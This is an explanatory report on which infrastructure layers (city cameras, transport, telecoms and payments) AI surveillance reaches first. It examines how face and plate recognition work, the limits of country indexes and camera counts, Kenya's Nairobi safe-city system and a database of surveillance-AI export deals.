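# Which infrastructure AI surveillance spreads through first: cities, transport, telecoms and payments

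## What does it mean for AI surveillance to spread through infrastructure?

AI surveillance is the monitoring of people with software that can recognise, classify or predict, and so do work that once needed an officer at a screen. Governments usually add it to infrastructure that already exists or that someone is buying for another reason, such as street cameras, roads and stations, telephone networks, and payment systems. The Carnegie Endowment researcher Steven Feldstein writes in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that the software automates jobs such as matching a photograph to footage, classifies information and flags what looks unusual, and processes enormous volumes of data. The software needs data, so it makes sense to ask which data-producing infrastructure it reaches first.

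### Four layers and five stages

The same city has four layers of infrastructure, each producing different records. The city layer consists of cameras and other sensors in streets and squares, which typically record something like a few seconds of video of someone crossing the road. The transport layer covers roads, stations, ports and airports. A plate reader on a ring road, for example, records a registration number with a time and a place. The telecoms layer consists of telephone and internet networks. A phone that is switched on stays in contact with nearby masts, so the operator can log which mast served it and when, even if the owner calls nobody. The payments layer includes banks, card networks, mobile money and fare cards. A tap at a ticket gate creates a record of a card number, an amount, a station and a time.

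These categories overlap. Some street cameras can switch to reading license plates, and fare gates in stations can take payments. Most cases can be classified by the kind of record created, so a tap that moves money belongs to payments, wherever the gate is.

Within a layer, surveillance can stop at any of five stages. The first is to *record* data with a sensor or a log. The second is to *connect* the data by bringing it to one place. For cameras, this is often a command centre, where staff watch and search the feeds. The third is to *analyse* the data with software, and the fourth is to *identify* someone by tying the result to a name. The fifth is to *enforce*, which is control rather than surveillance and means fining, stopping, blocking or arresting someone.

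Suppose a woman drives from a suburb to a station, takes a train to the centre and walks across a square to her office. A plate reader photographs her car, phone masts log her phone, the fare gate charges her card, and a camera films her on the square. If the camera writes to an on-site recorder that erases its footage every month, the city layer has stopped short of the connect stage. The phone and fare companies hold their logs centrally from the start because they need them to charge her. Telecoms and payments therefore tend to reach the connect stage as a side effect of billing, while a city has to pay for cables and a command centre.

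Software can then read the number plate in the picture of her car, convert her face into a template, detect that her phone makes the same journey every weekday, and score her fare payment as ordinary. A vehicle register identifies the car's keeper, the phone company identifies the subscriber, and the bank identifies the cardholder. If her insurance has lapsed, police may stop her at the next junction.

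The stages can come in a different order. A bank normally knows its customers' names before their first payment, so it can identify them before it analyses anything.

### How software matches a face

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, breaks face recognition into three steps. Software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to others in a database.

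The template is a list of numbers. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, tested a typical system on videos of Brazilian politicians. Their neural network takes a crop of the face, 112 pixels on each side, and returns 512 numbers. One can think of these as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Training pushes two pictures of one person to point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people to point apart. To compare arrows x and y, the system computes their cosine similarity:

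S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both lengths. The result is 1 when the directions are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. *City Sentinel* (2026), a prototype for city surveillance, uses a threshold of 0.35, while POST gives 0.6 for some British police systems. The scores come from different software, so 0.6 is not necessarily stricter. *City Sentinel* needs about two kilobytes of memory per template, so a million people's templates would fit into about two gigabytes. Memory therefore barely limits how many faces a city could search for.

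In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people's pictures, and notifies an officer when a match score exceeds a threshold. The best public illustration of the trade-off between false alerts and missed matches is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory used video of 401 recruits who had walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, and compared their faces with about 180,000 custody photographs. It then scaled down the number of false alerts to estimate how many there would be with shorter, more realistic watchlists, since false alerts fall roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

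At a threshold of 55 on this product's scale, the software recognised people on the list 89% of the time. With 18,000 pictures on the list, it would wrongly flag about one in 5,700 people who were not on it. Lowering the threshold to 45 raises the recognition rate to 94%, but also raises the false alert rate to one in 830. On one test day, about 38,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street in eight hours. At those rates, the higher threshold would have produced about seven false alerts that day and the lower one about 46. With the full list of 180,000, the lower threshold would have produced more than 450.

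These rates are rough, because the estimate at threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts from three people. At threshold 45 with the full list, the false alert rate also differed by race, at 5% for Black women and zero for white women.

Image quality matters as much as the threshold. Searching a gallery of 70,861 official portraits, the network that Diano and colleagues tested ranked the right politician first for 99.97% of clear faces and 19% of poor ones. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers used a similarity score to sort the frames into clear and poor. Still, the poor frames were, as expected, profiles, covered faces and low-resolution images. A city's traffic camera, mounted high on a pole at a junction, may produce many such frames, in which case buying the software does not get the city to the identify stage.

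### How software reads plates and finds patterns

Number-plate recognition is an easier problem, because plates are designed to be read and use a small set of characters. The software finds the plate in the image, converts it to text and adds the time, the place and the camera's identifier. The Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) require a fixed camera to capture 98% of visible plates and read 95% of those correctly, which means correctly reading about 93% of all visible plates. If a plate is on a list of vehicles of interest, an alarm should normally follow within four seconds.

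The January 2025 version of the police's data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2020), says that about 12,000 fixed and 1,900 mobile camera sets submit over 100 million number plate reads a day. If the cameras only met the minimum accuracy standard, up to five million of those reads could be wrong. The national system keeps the reads for a year, including those of vehicles that were of no interest at the time, so that investigators can search them later. By contrast, the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* says that British live facial recognition systems blur the face of anyone not on the watchlist and delete their biometric data immediately. These safeguards depend on rules, because the technology would work just as well without them.

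Phone and payment records need no recognition step because they are already text and numbers. Some software analyses them using fixed rules. Transaction monitoring, banks' automated screening for fraud, money laundering and sanctions, may flag any transfer above a set sum or to a name on a sanctions list. Other software learns what a customer normally does and scores each departure from it, such as three phones bought abroad on a card usually used for groceries in one town. With connection records, an analyst can treat each phone as a point and each call as a line, and look for clusters. Two phones that connect to the same masts at the same times, day after day, probably travel together.

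Almost any log can be used for surveillance. In *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*, Kerley repeats the China scholar Samantha Hoffman's example of a smart electricity meter, which gives the utility better readings but also lets police spot unusual consumption that might point to an illegal gathering.

### Registers of names

The woman's commute leaves records of her number plate, SIM number, card number and face. None of these includes her name, and they share no common identifier. Identity registers link such records to people. Vehicle registration ties the plate to a keeper, SIM registration (a legal duty to show identification when buying a phone line) ties the number to a subscriber, and a bank's customer file ties the card to its holder. If all three files also contain her national ID number, one query can join the records of the whole trip.

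Britain's number plate reading system, for example, takes data from the vehicle licensing agency, the motor insurers' bureau and the Police National Computer. The national standards treat every plate read as personal data because users can look up the people linked to the plate.

The ties to a person differ in strength. A car's registered keeper may not be driving it, and a phone's subscriber may have lent it to someone else. A face match concerns the person in front of the camera, but it yields a name only if the database holds that person's picture. A watchlist holds few people, while the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records and the British passport database covers more than 45 million people. POST reports that police forces were found in 2024 to have run face searches on the passport database. Access to this larger database made existing footage more revealing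 without any city having to buy a camera.

Registers therefore don't belong to any single layer, and a government that completes a register can move several layers to the identify stage at once. Roberts (2023), in *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa*, treats biometric identification as a separate category from safe cities, social media surveillance and the interception of internet and mobile traffic. Kerley notes that "data fusion" platforms in China go further by merging street camera footage with records such as WeChat accounts.

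### Three meanings of "first"

A layer of infrastructure can rank first because its AI surveillance began earliest, operates in the most countries, or has received the most government spending. Each measure has its own bias. The earliest use may have been a small trial that nobody repeated. A count of countries includes partial adoption on the same terms as full adoption. Britain, for example, counts as a user of live facial recognition, although only 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026.

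Surveillance spending tends to go to systems that need a lot of hardware. A study of 11 African countries found at least $2 billion of spending on Chinese public-space surveillance, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), and Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) puts Nigeria's share above $470 million. Pakistan, by Feldstein's account, paid $18.5 million for a system to monitor online traffic. Nigeria's figure is about 25 times Pakistan's, but the ratio doesn't measure how closely each country watches people, because cameras need poles and cables, whereas monitoring equipment plugs into a network that telecom companies have already paid for.

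An invented region of ten countries shows how much the answers can differ. The dates are the earliest in any of the ten countries, and "identify in public" means that police can find out the name of someone in a street or station.

| Layer | Record | Analyse | Identify in public | Countries that analyse | Spent on analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 2004 | 2016 | 2017 | 6 | $900 million |
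| Transport | 2002 | 2010 | 2019 | 7 | $200 million |
| Telecoms | 1995 | 2012 | 2020 | 9 | $150 million |
| Payments | 1999 | 2006 | 2022 | 8 | $60 million |

Telecoms were the first to record data, because operators needed call logs for billing. Payments were the first to analyse data, because banks were losing money to fraud. The city was the first to identify people in public, since the vehicle register stayed on paper until 2019, SIM registration began in 2020 and fare cards carried no names until 2022. Even for analysis alone, which layer counts as first depends on the measure. Payments lead by date, telecoms by number of countries and the city by money.

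### Smart cities and safe cities

Much of the published evidence concerns "smart cities" or "safe cities", and the two terms refer to different purchases. A smart city is a broad programme of urban sensors and data systems. Kerley notes that definitions vary widely and sometimes include free public Wi-Fi or a web portal. UN-Habitat's *Draft international guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025) define a people-centred smart city by aims such as quality of life, participation and human rights, so it is hard to tell from the label what a city has bought.

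A "safe city" is a security package that a city may buy on its own or as part of a smart-city programme. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, describes the usual Chinese offer as thousands of cameras with face and number-plate recognition, often with a control room where police can follow people in real time.

*Watching Huawei's “Safe Cities”*, published in 2019 by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts an agreement as a Safe City agreement if it uses that name or includes at least one of Huawei's public-safety products: command centres, CCTV, video analysis, face or plate recognition, social media monitoring, or detectors for crowds, noise, abandoned objects and unusual situations. It excludes projects for Wi-Fi, traffic congestion, energy or online government services unless they are bundled with one of these products.

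So a congestion system does not count, but adding one plate reader would make it count. CCTV that only records people counts as much as face recognition that identifies them. Feldstein's index instead puts smart and safe cities in a single category, defined as urban networks of thousands of sensors that send real-time data to help manage the city. That category could include both a city that networked its traffic lights and one that gave its police a command centre.

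## How is the spread counted, and what do the counts miss?

Researchers mostly measure the spread of AI surveillance by counting countries or cameras. To count countries, they search published documents for systems that analyse footage or identify people. Camera counts usually cover only the recording stage, because a camera looks much the same whether or not software is analysing its footage. Neither method was designed to compare cities with transport, telecoms and payments.

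### The Carnegie index

The main country count is the index Feldstein (2019) compiled for the Carnegie Endowment. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* covers 176 countries and records whether public sources document AI surveillance by each government, and of what type. One full-time researcher and some volunteers went through news articles, company documents, academic papers and NGO reports. They gave most weight to large international newspapers and magazines, then to national media. They counted blog posts and similar web pages only if several other sources backed them up. Most of the material dated from 2017 to 2019.

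*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) extended the list to 179 countries and added a category for social media surveillance.

| Countries | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 176 | 179 |
| With any AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Smart-city or safe-city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | no category | 38 |

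"Smart policing" means feeding data such as past arrests, locations and camera footage into software that helps police respond to crimes or predict them. The number of countries listed as using it is 52 in the 2019 paper's summary and 53 in its main text. Most countries appear in more than one row.

Feldstein counts each country as either having a system or not, regardless of the system's size. He chose this method because he had so little information about actual use that any intensity score would have mostly reflected the researcher's own judgement.

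The total is a minimum. In 2019, Feldstein left out eight countries (Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan) because he had only circumstantial or anecdotal evidence for them. With slightly better sources, the total could have been 83.

People have drawn conclusions from the total that it doesn't support. *AI technologies*, a web page by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, uses the 75 countries to estimate that more than 6.9 billion people are affected, or 87% of the world's population. That figure appears to count everyone who lives in those countries, including villagers hundreds of kilometres from the nearest camera.

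### Why the total rose

The total grew by 22 countries, or 29%, between the two editions. Some of this growth is probably real adoption, but the index doesn't distinguish new systems from newly discovered ones.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty with counts of harm from AI. A raw count of incidents rises when systems become more harmful, when more people use them, or when journalists report more incidents. If 130 countries had AI surveillance in both 2019 and 2022, and the Carnegie researchers found 58% of them in 2019 and 75% in 2022, the index's total would rise from 75 to 97 even though no new country had adopted it.

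If a search misses the same share of countries every time, the growth rate it finds is still correct even if its totals are too low. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers for this reason. But the Carnegie search changed between editions. By March 2022 there were about two and a half more years of documents to search, and Feldstein had widened the subject from AI to "AI and big data". A government could now qualify by monitoring social media alone. Since the sources went back to 2012, a system installed in 2016 could also enter the index for the first time in 2022.

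An earlier comparison shows how much the count might depend on the search. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 18 of 65 countries in the year to May 2018. About a year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65 and described this as a rise. The two counts came from different teams, and Feldstein's was looking specifically for this technology, though many of the 29 additional governments may also have bought Chinese systems in the meantime.

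### Categories that cut across the layers

The index's categories don't match the four layers. A city platform is defined by where it is used, whereas facial recognition is a method that police can use in a street, a station or an airport. A single project can put a country in both categories. In Belgrade, for example, Huawei planned to install 1,000 cameras with face and number-plate recognition at 800 locations.

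The city category also includes systems that use the other layers. Feldstein's examples of smart-city platforms include the crowd-control system for pilgrims in Mecca, which analyses live video at the holy sites and along a metro line. His main example of smart policing in China is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. It combines camera footage with data from devices that eavesdrop on wireless networks, number plates scanned at checkpoints, and banking records. The index counts this platform under policing, although it draws on all four layers.

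Some uses have no category. Both editions exclude automated border control, the gates at airports and crossings that compare a traveller's face with a passport and with watchlists. In 2019 Feldstein classed these gates as "enabling" technology, alongside cloud computing, although they clearly reach the identify stage. The 2022 edition also leaves out private premises such as shopping centres and hospitals. An appendix to the 2019 paper lists phone tapping, location tracking and packet inspection as "communications surveillance", which is separate from AI surveillance and doesn't count towards the total. Neither edition has a category for payments. The social media category comes closest to telecoms, but software can read public posts without access to a phone company's network.

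The index has columns that cover the $126 million camera system with facial recognition that Uganda bought from Huawei, but none for hands-on help with spying. Feldstein cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track opponents through phone data and intercept their encrypted messages.

The index therefore can't show that AI surveillance spreads through cities first. Its counts don't put city platforms first either. Both editions record facial recognition in more countries than city platforms, and by 2022 the same was true of smart policing.

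Comparitech's *Facial recognition around the world* organises its count by place. It examined the 100 most populous countries for facial recognition in government, police, airports, schools, banks, workplaces, and buses and trains. That is closer to a comparison of infrastructure layers, though it covers only one technology. Banks also often use facial recognition to let customers into their own accounts, which is different from a state watching what people buy.

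### IPVM's criticism

Reporters at IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, checked the 2019 index against their knowledge of the industry. Their article, *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, argues that the index overcounted AI surveillance in some cases and undercounted it in others.

They thought the count of 75 countries was far too low, because Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, had made AI a standard part of its products and was selling them in nearly every country. Anyone in the United States could order online the same model of facial recognition camera that Hikvision supplied in Xinjiang.

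They also found sources that had nothing to do with AI. These included 2009 case studies from China and South Korea about simple network cameras made by the Swedish company Axis, and an undated one about conventional cameras on the Los Angeles metro. The Canadian sources included a document from the city of Markham about sensors for water leaks, flooding and energy use. Another described shopping malls that were trying out face recognition.

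Feldstein replied that he was interested in large-scale government use. He wrote that a police department with a few standalone cameras reveals little, whereas a capital city with 1,000 facial recognition cameras linked to an operations centre is "a much different story". He said that Markham had never counted towards Canada's entry, because a smart-city source also needed a safe-city tag. He relabelled such sources to make that clearer and removed the mall and the Axis material.

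Feldstein's answer deals fairly well with the first objection, because a camera for sale in a country isn't evidence that its government uses one. But the index has no minimum size, so it doesn't separate the large systems that interest him from small ones. Removing a bad source changes the total only if a country had no other evidence, and China and South Korea had plenty.

The errors matter more for the list of suppliers. IPVM pointed out that ranking companies by number of countries favours firms that publish a lot about their projects, such as Huawei and IBM. IBM had cancelled its video analytics programme in spring 2019, months before the index listed it in 11 countries. Other researchers have since built a dataset of trade deals from the index's bibliography, so mistakes in the sources could carry over into that dataset.

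### Cameras visible from the road

In *Surveilling Surveillance*, Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021) looked for cameras in Google Street View images instead of using documents. They chose 16 cities: ten dense American ones plus Tokyo, Seoul, Bangkok, Singapore, London and Paris. In each city, they picked 100,000 random points on the road network and used one image per point, facing one side of the street.

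A camera typically fills 30 to 50 pixels in a picture of more than 400,000. The researchers trained a neural network to find cameras, using pictures taken near known ones in San Francisco. In tests it found 63% of the cameras. Only 58% of the things it marked were cameras, and the rest included street lamps and parking meters, so three people independently checked each candidate.

Human checking removes false detections but can't bring back the cameras that the software missed. The researchers corrected for those, and for the streets they hadn't sampled, with a simple formula:

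K = n / (c × r)

K is the estimated number of cameras in the city, n is the number of confirmed detections, c is the share of the city's roadside in the sample, and r is the share of cameras that the software finds, which is 0.63. In New York, 100,000 pictures showing 29 metres each cover 2,900 km of roadside. The city has 16,362 km of road, or about 32,700 km of roadside counting both sides, so c is about 0.089. The 556 confirmed detections then give roughly 10,000 cameras, close to the published estimate of 10,100.

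Seoul had the highest density, at 0.95 cameras per kilometre of road, followed by Paris at 0.76 and Boston at 0.63. London had 0.45, and Los Angeles had the lowest, at 0.16. In the American cities, cameras appeared about twice as often in pictures from areas where half the residents belonged to ethnic minorities as in pictures from areas where a tenth did. This difference persisted after adjustment for land use, and no national count can show it.

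The study offers no evidence on growth. The original version included estimates over time, but Sheng and colleagues withdrew them after finding that their program had selected the oldest available picture at each point instead of the newest. The error also affects the remaining estimates. The pictures date from 2015 to 2021 for the American cities, London and Paris, but may go back to 2007 for Seoul, Tokyo, Bangkok and Singapore, so the comparison that puts Seoul ahead of New York uses pictures from different years.

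The published margins of error are also too narrow. The researchers calculated them as if the software found exactly 0.63 of the cameras in every city, but they measured that share only in San Francisco. If the software found only half of Seoul's cameras, the estimate there would rise from 13,900 to about 17,500, a change far larger than the stated standard error of 500.

Pictures taken from the road miss indoor cameras, hidden cameras and most doorbell cameras. They also don't show who owns a camera, whether it works, whether anyone stores the footage or whether software analyses it. Some of the cameras may be decoys. The study therefore measures only the record stage, and does so approximately.

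### Camera counts that disagree

Most rankings of "the most surveilled cities" come from companies that collect figures from officials and the press. Comparitech, a commercial technology website, covers 150 cities and tries to count public cameras, including number-plate readers and cameras on public transport. Its counts for six cities can be compared with the street-view estimates.

| City | Visible from the road (Sheng and colleagues) | Public cameras (Comparitech) | Ratio |
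|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 21,700 | 49,841 | 2 |
| Seoul | 13,900 | 243,426 | 18 |
| London | 13,000 | over 130,000 | 10 |
| New York | 10,100 | 80,303 | 8 |
| Los Angeles | 3,300 | 46,766 | 14 |
| Singapore | 1,100 | 112,999 | 103 |

The numbers on the right should be higher, since they are more recent and include cameras inside stations and housing estates. But the ratio between the two counts ranges from 2 to 103, so one can't be converted into the other by multiplying by a constant. Tokyo ranks first of the six cities by one method and fifth by the other.

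For China, Comparitech divides an estimated 700 million cameras by the national population and applies the resulting rate, about 494 cameras per 1,000 people, to every city. This gives an estimate of 15 million cameras for Shanghai. Security Magazine reported that an earlier edition put the number at 2.9 million. Because the method changed, we can't tell from the two figures how many cameras Shanghai added in between, though it may well have added many.

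In other cities, the counts change for administrative reasons. Lahore entered the top ten because police had mapped 400,000 private cameras. Without those it would have about 10,000, or 0.7 per 1,000 people instead of 28. Mapping can help police learn where to ask for footage, but a mapped camera isn't necessarily connected to anything. Delhi dropped in the ranking because an earlier edition had included some proposed cameras that the authorities had not installed.

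Which city ranks first depends on which cameras are counted. NeoMam Studios counted cameras that governments control or can access and left out private cameras with no network link. It put Washington, D.C., first among major cities, with 44 cameras per 1,000 people. Comparitech's *CCTV surveillance in the most populated cities in the United States* added police body cameras and dashboard cameras, among others, and put Atlanta first, with 124 per 1,000. In the street-view study, Washington ranked seventh among the ten American cities.

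### Which systems leave a public trace

A city that buys cameras usually wants people to know. The mayor can open the command centre, the supplier can publish a case study, and residents can see the cameras. Feldstein notes that many of the safe-city case studies on Huawei's website came from towns in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Huawei also said that its smart-city technology had spread from 40 countries in 2017 to 90 in 2018. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, could link the company to 75 projects that combined smart cities with public security. The two figures measure different things, but a company selling the technology has good reason to prefer the wider definition.

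Telecoms interception is hard to see because the equipment sits in an operator's building and an intelligence agency gains nothing by advertising it. In Uganda, Reuters reported the price of the cameras, while the interception came to light through an investigation. Bank monitoring is also hard to see because it runs inside ordinary compliance software. If 100 countries analysed street footage and another 100 analysed phone records, but a search of public documents found 70 of the first group and 25 of the second, cities would appear to be far ahead of telecoms when the two were level. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the counts can't be corrected for them. An empty cell for telecoms is therefore weak evidence that no surveillance is there.

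The choice of sources probably also biases where AI surveillance appears to have spread. News-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues note for AI incidents. Feldstein found AI surveillance in less than a quarter of sub-Saharan African countries and attributed this to technological underdevelopment. Sparse coverage of the region in the newspapers he ranked highest could partly explain the low count.

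Public enthusiasm can also make the counts too high. A Thai minister boasted to the economist Somkiat Tangkitvanich about the smart city in Phuket, where tourists might wear wristbands that let officials track them. Somkiat told Feldstein that Phuket actually got free Wi-Fi. In Kenya, a smart-city project had barely started after 13 years, according to Feldstein's later essay.

Delivery also doesn't prove that a government uses the system. Feldstein reports that many governments were disappointed by what they bought, in some cases because they lacked trained staff or the parts didn't work together. People he interviewed in the Philippines called the Chinese equipment there largely "security theater". Yet the description of the 2022 index refers to the same 97 countries both as having acquired these capabilities and as actively using them.

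### How recent the evidence is

Feldstein last updated the index in March 2022, so it omits anything governments have bought since then. The Carnegie Endowment web page that presents the index, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still describes the 2019 edition, which covered 176 countries.

Camera counts are newer. Comparitech's world ranking dates from June 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Comparitech Report Highlights Rise in Global Surveillance, Spotlights U.S. Cities* (2025). PetaPixel's *These Cities Have the Most Surveillance Cameras in The World* (2025) covered NeoMam's ranking that August. Neither ranking shows how many of the cameras feed AI software.

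*Breaking Down UK Surveillance Levels* (Alger, 2026) describes how Comparitech sent freedom of information requests to 48 police bodies and 380 councils, asking about cameras, facial recognition and number-plate recognition. The Metropolitan Police had the most cameras, 31,077. Asking the owners directly avoids much of the bias towards projects that make the news, but these requests miss private cameras, which presumably make up most of the country's total of about 21 million. The method also depends on officials answering. Eduardo Ferreyra, a campaigner, told Feldstein that governments in Argentina avoid publishing surveillance contracts and delay or ignore requests for information.

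## What does the record of smart-city exports show?

Exports of surveillance equipment to foreign police forces are among the better-documented parts of the spread of AI surveillance, because a sale usually produces a contract, a loan agreement or a supplier's press release. Nearly all of these documents concern city systems rather than transport, telecoms or payments. They show when a government signed, who supplied the system and sometimes what it cost. They are less useful for learning how the police used it, because software that identifies people can be added years after the signing.

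### What the package contains

A safe-city supplier typically offers cameras, a network to carry the footage, a command centre, training, maintenance and often a loan. The Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014) lists four components of Kenya's system: a digital radio network, a command centre, video surveillance and internet connections for police stations. According to GISWatch, a review of internet rights around the world, the plan was for 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa, high-speed internet at 195 police stations, a 4G network with 80 base stations, and 7,600 police radios that could also handle photographs and video.

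The price was 14.9 billion shillings, with 12.7 billion for building the system and 2.2 billion for five years of maintenance. Business Daily's *Safaricom gets go-ahead on Sh15bn security contract* put the total at about $165 million. Much of what Kenya bought was a private phone network for the police, separate from the commercial network but using some of the same masts.

### Nairobi, from tender to facial recognition

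Kenya had been trying to replace its police radios since 2002, when Tetra Radio won a licence but failed to pay the $5.2 million it had bid. In 2012 the government tried again with a project that included surveillance and had Chinese government financing, on terms that let only Chinese firms bid. ZTE beat Huawei, which appealed and lost. The head of the public service then cancelled the tender amid complaints about inflated prices.

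In September 2013, al-Shabab militants killed 67 people at Nairobi's Westgate shopping complex. According to Coda Story, politicians were under extreme pressure to respond. On 24 March 2014, the police asked to buy a system without competitive bidding, and a special tender committee agreed the next day. The interior ministry awarded the contract to Safaricom, Kenya's leading mobile operator, on 8 May. Members of parliament held up the signing while they investigated, then approved the deal in July.

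Safaricom brought in Huawei to provide the infrastructure. The Standard's *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender* reported that evaluators had disqualified Huawei from a similar tender two years earlier because they thought it lacked the capacity to do the job.

The later dates come from several sources. Matinde (2014), in *Kenya*, reports the signing, and The Standard's *Nairobi's high-powered CCTV cameras* gives the launch date. Ondego (2016) quotes the police chief, Joseph Boinnet, on how the work was progressing, and Biometric Update's *Kenyan police launch facial recognition on urban CCTV network* covers the introduction of face matching.

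| Date | Event | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Ministry awards the contract | None |
| November 2014 | Government and Safaricom sign | None |
| May 2015 | President Kenyatta launches the system, and police begin tracing cars by their plates | Record, connect, analyse; identify for vehicles |
| June 2016 | Boinnet says that facial recognition is still being fitted | No change |
| September 2018 | Police launch facial recognition | Identify, for faces |

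Facial recognition came 40 months after number-plate recognition and 52 months after the contract award, although it had been part of the plan from the start. Nation's *Police control hub to be up in 6 months* reported that the cameras would recognise faces and number plates automatically.

The Japanese company NEC eventually installed the missing live facial recognition software at the command centre, according to Business Today's *Big brother gets bigger*. Until then, officers could follow someone on screen or replay footage, but they couldn't tell from a face alone whether the person had a criminal record. The article adds that police could build their database of faces from pictures that Kenya's national registration bureau and electoral commission held for other purposes.

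The system's weaknesses were already public by then. When Chris Msando, the electoral commission's technology manager, was murdered, the cameras caught part of his journey. His car then vanished from view, and police later said the cameras had gone off.

Kenya adopted facial recognition in 2018, four years after the 2014 contract, so the contract date is a poor measure of when adoption happened. The supplier's nationality is also less clear than Huawei's involvement suggests. Coda Story calls Nairobi Huawei's first safe-city project in Africa, but the main contractor was Kenyan and the face matching was Japanese.

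Kenya is buying surveillance systems again. *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced cameras and command centres in June 2026 for Nairobi, Mombasa, Nakuru, Nyeri, Kisumu and Eldoret. Murkomen cited pickpocketing, theft and juvenile gangs in central Nairobi, where police cameras have operated since 2015.

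### Early counts of agreements and countries

The first counts of these exports defined adoption differently. A 2019 CSIS study of Huawei's safe cities found 73 agreements in 52 countries, counting any agreement that included at least one public-safety product. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, found that police or other security agencies in at least 80 countries had adopted platforms from Chinese companies between 2008 and 2019. Greitens included more suppliers and counted countries with a police platform rather than agreements with Huawei, so the difference between 52 and 80 countries doesn't reflect growth.

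Counts for Africa alone differ in the same way. Jili writes in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* that 16 African governments use Huawei surveillance technology. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* names nine countries with Chinese-backed smart-city surveillance. Its list omits Nigeria and Egypt, where other researchers report thousands of Chinese-supplied cameras.

### A database of 1,636 deals

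The largest study of this trade is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2025 draft by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. They started with the 1,300 sources in the Carnegie index's bibliography, used language software to extract the exporter, importer, company and year from the text of each, and had a research assistant check the results. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.

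The researchers then searched the websites and news coverage of every company the Carnegie report mentioned, which produced another 15,351 documents and brought the total to 1,377 deals. To reduce any bias in Carnegie's choice of companies, they added a list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms from a commercial financial database. The final count was 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

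A human verified every entry, so false deals should be rare. To check for missed deals, the researchers reread all 206 documents about Google that the software had rejected and found two real deals.

China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The rest of the analysis covers only the 100 largest economies. In that group, China had somewhat more deals than the United States (238 to 211) and reached many more countries (83 to 57).

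The average country in this group made 13.2 import deals, of which 10.4 (79%) were for smart cities. These averages are approximate, since they imply about 1,320 deals in all and the text gives 1,488. Across the full sample, China exported the most smart-city deals, with 158, and Germany came second with 124. German exports get far less attention than American ones in this debate.

The four-fifths share for cities can't be extended to all AI surveillance, because the researchers defined the trade around facial recognition and searched firms that sell it. A phone-interception system or a bank's monitoring software therefore had little chance of entering the database. The smart-city label may also cover other kinds of infrastructure. One of the draft's example deals is for the German firm Bosch's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, which is transport infrastructure.

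### Who sells to whom, and when

Beraja and colleagues compare surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced products, such as those related to robotics and genomics. Their basic model is:

trade = β₀ + β₁·China + β₂·AI + β₃·(China × AI) + controls

For each pair of countries and each product, "trade" is 1 if the exporter sold that product to the importer and 0 if it didn't. "China" is 1 when China is the exporter, and "AI" is 1 when the product is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₃ is the extra chance of a sale when the exporter is China and the product is surveillance AI, beyond what either fact predicts alone. The estimate is 0.474, or 47 percentage points, with a standard error of 3 points.

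That figure should be read with caution. In the same model, β₂ is −0.356, so the net difference for China between surveillance AI and other products is +0.118, meaning China would be 12 points more likely to sell a country surveillance AI than some other advanced product. But in the analysis of China's exports alone, it is 60 points less likely to do so if the buyer is a mature democracy, and about 38 points less likely otherwise. It's hard to see how both results could hold for nearly the same set of countries. The plain count of 83 countries against 57 is safer evidence of China's reach.

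Autocracies and weak democracies are about as likely as mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given exporter. They are 3.8 points less likely to buy other advanced products, but that gap shrinks by 3.3 points for surveillance AI. The draft's abstract describes them as more likely to import surveillance AI, which is true only relative to their other purchases. In raw numbers, mature democracies import more than twice as much, with 18.2 deals per country against 8.5.

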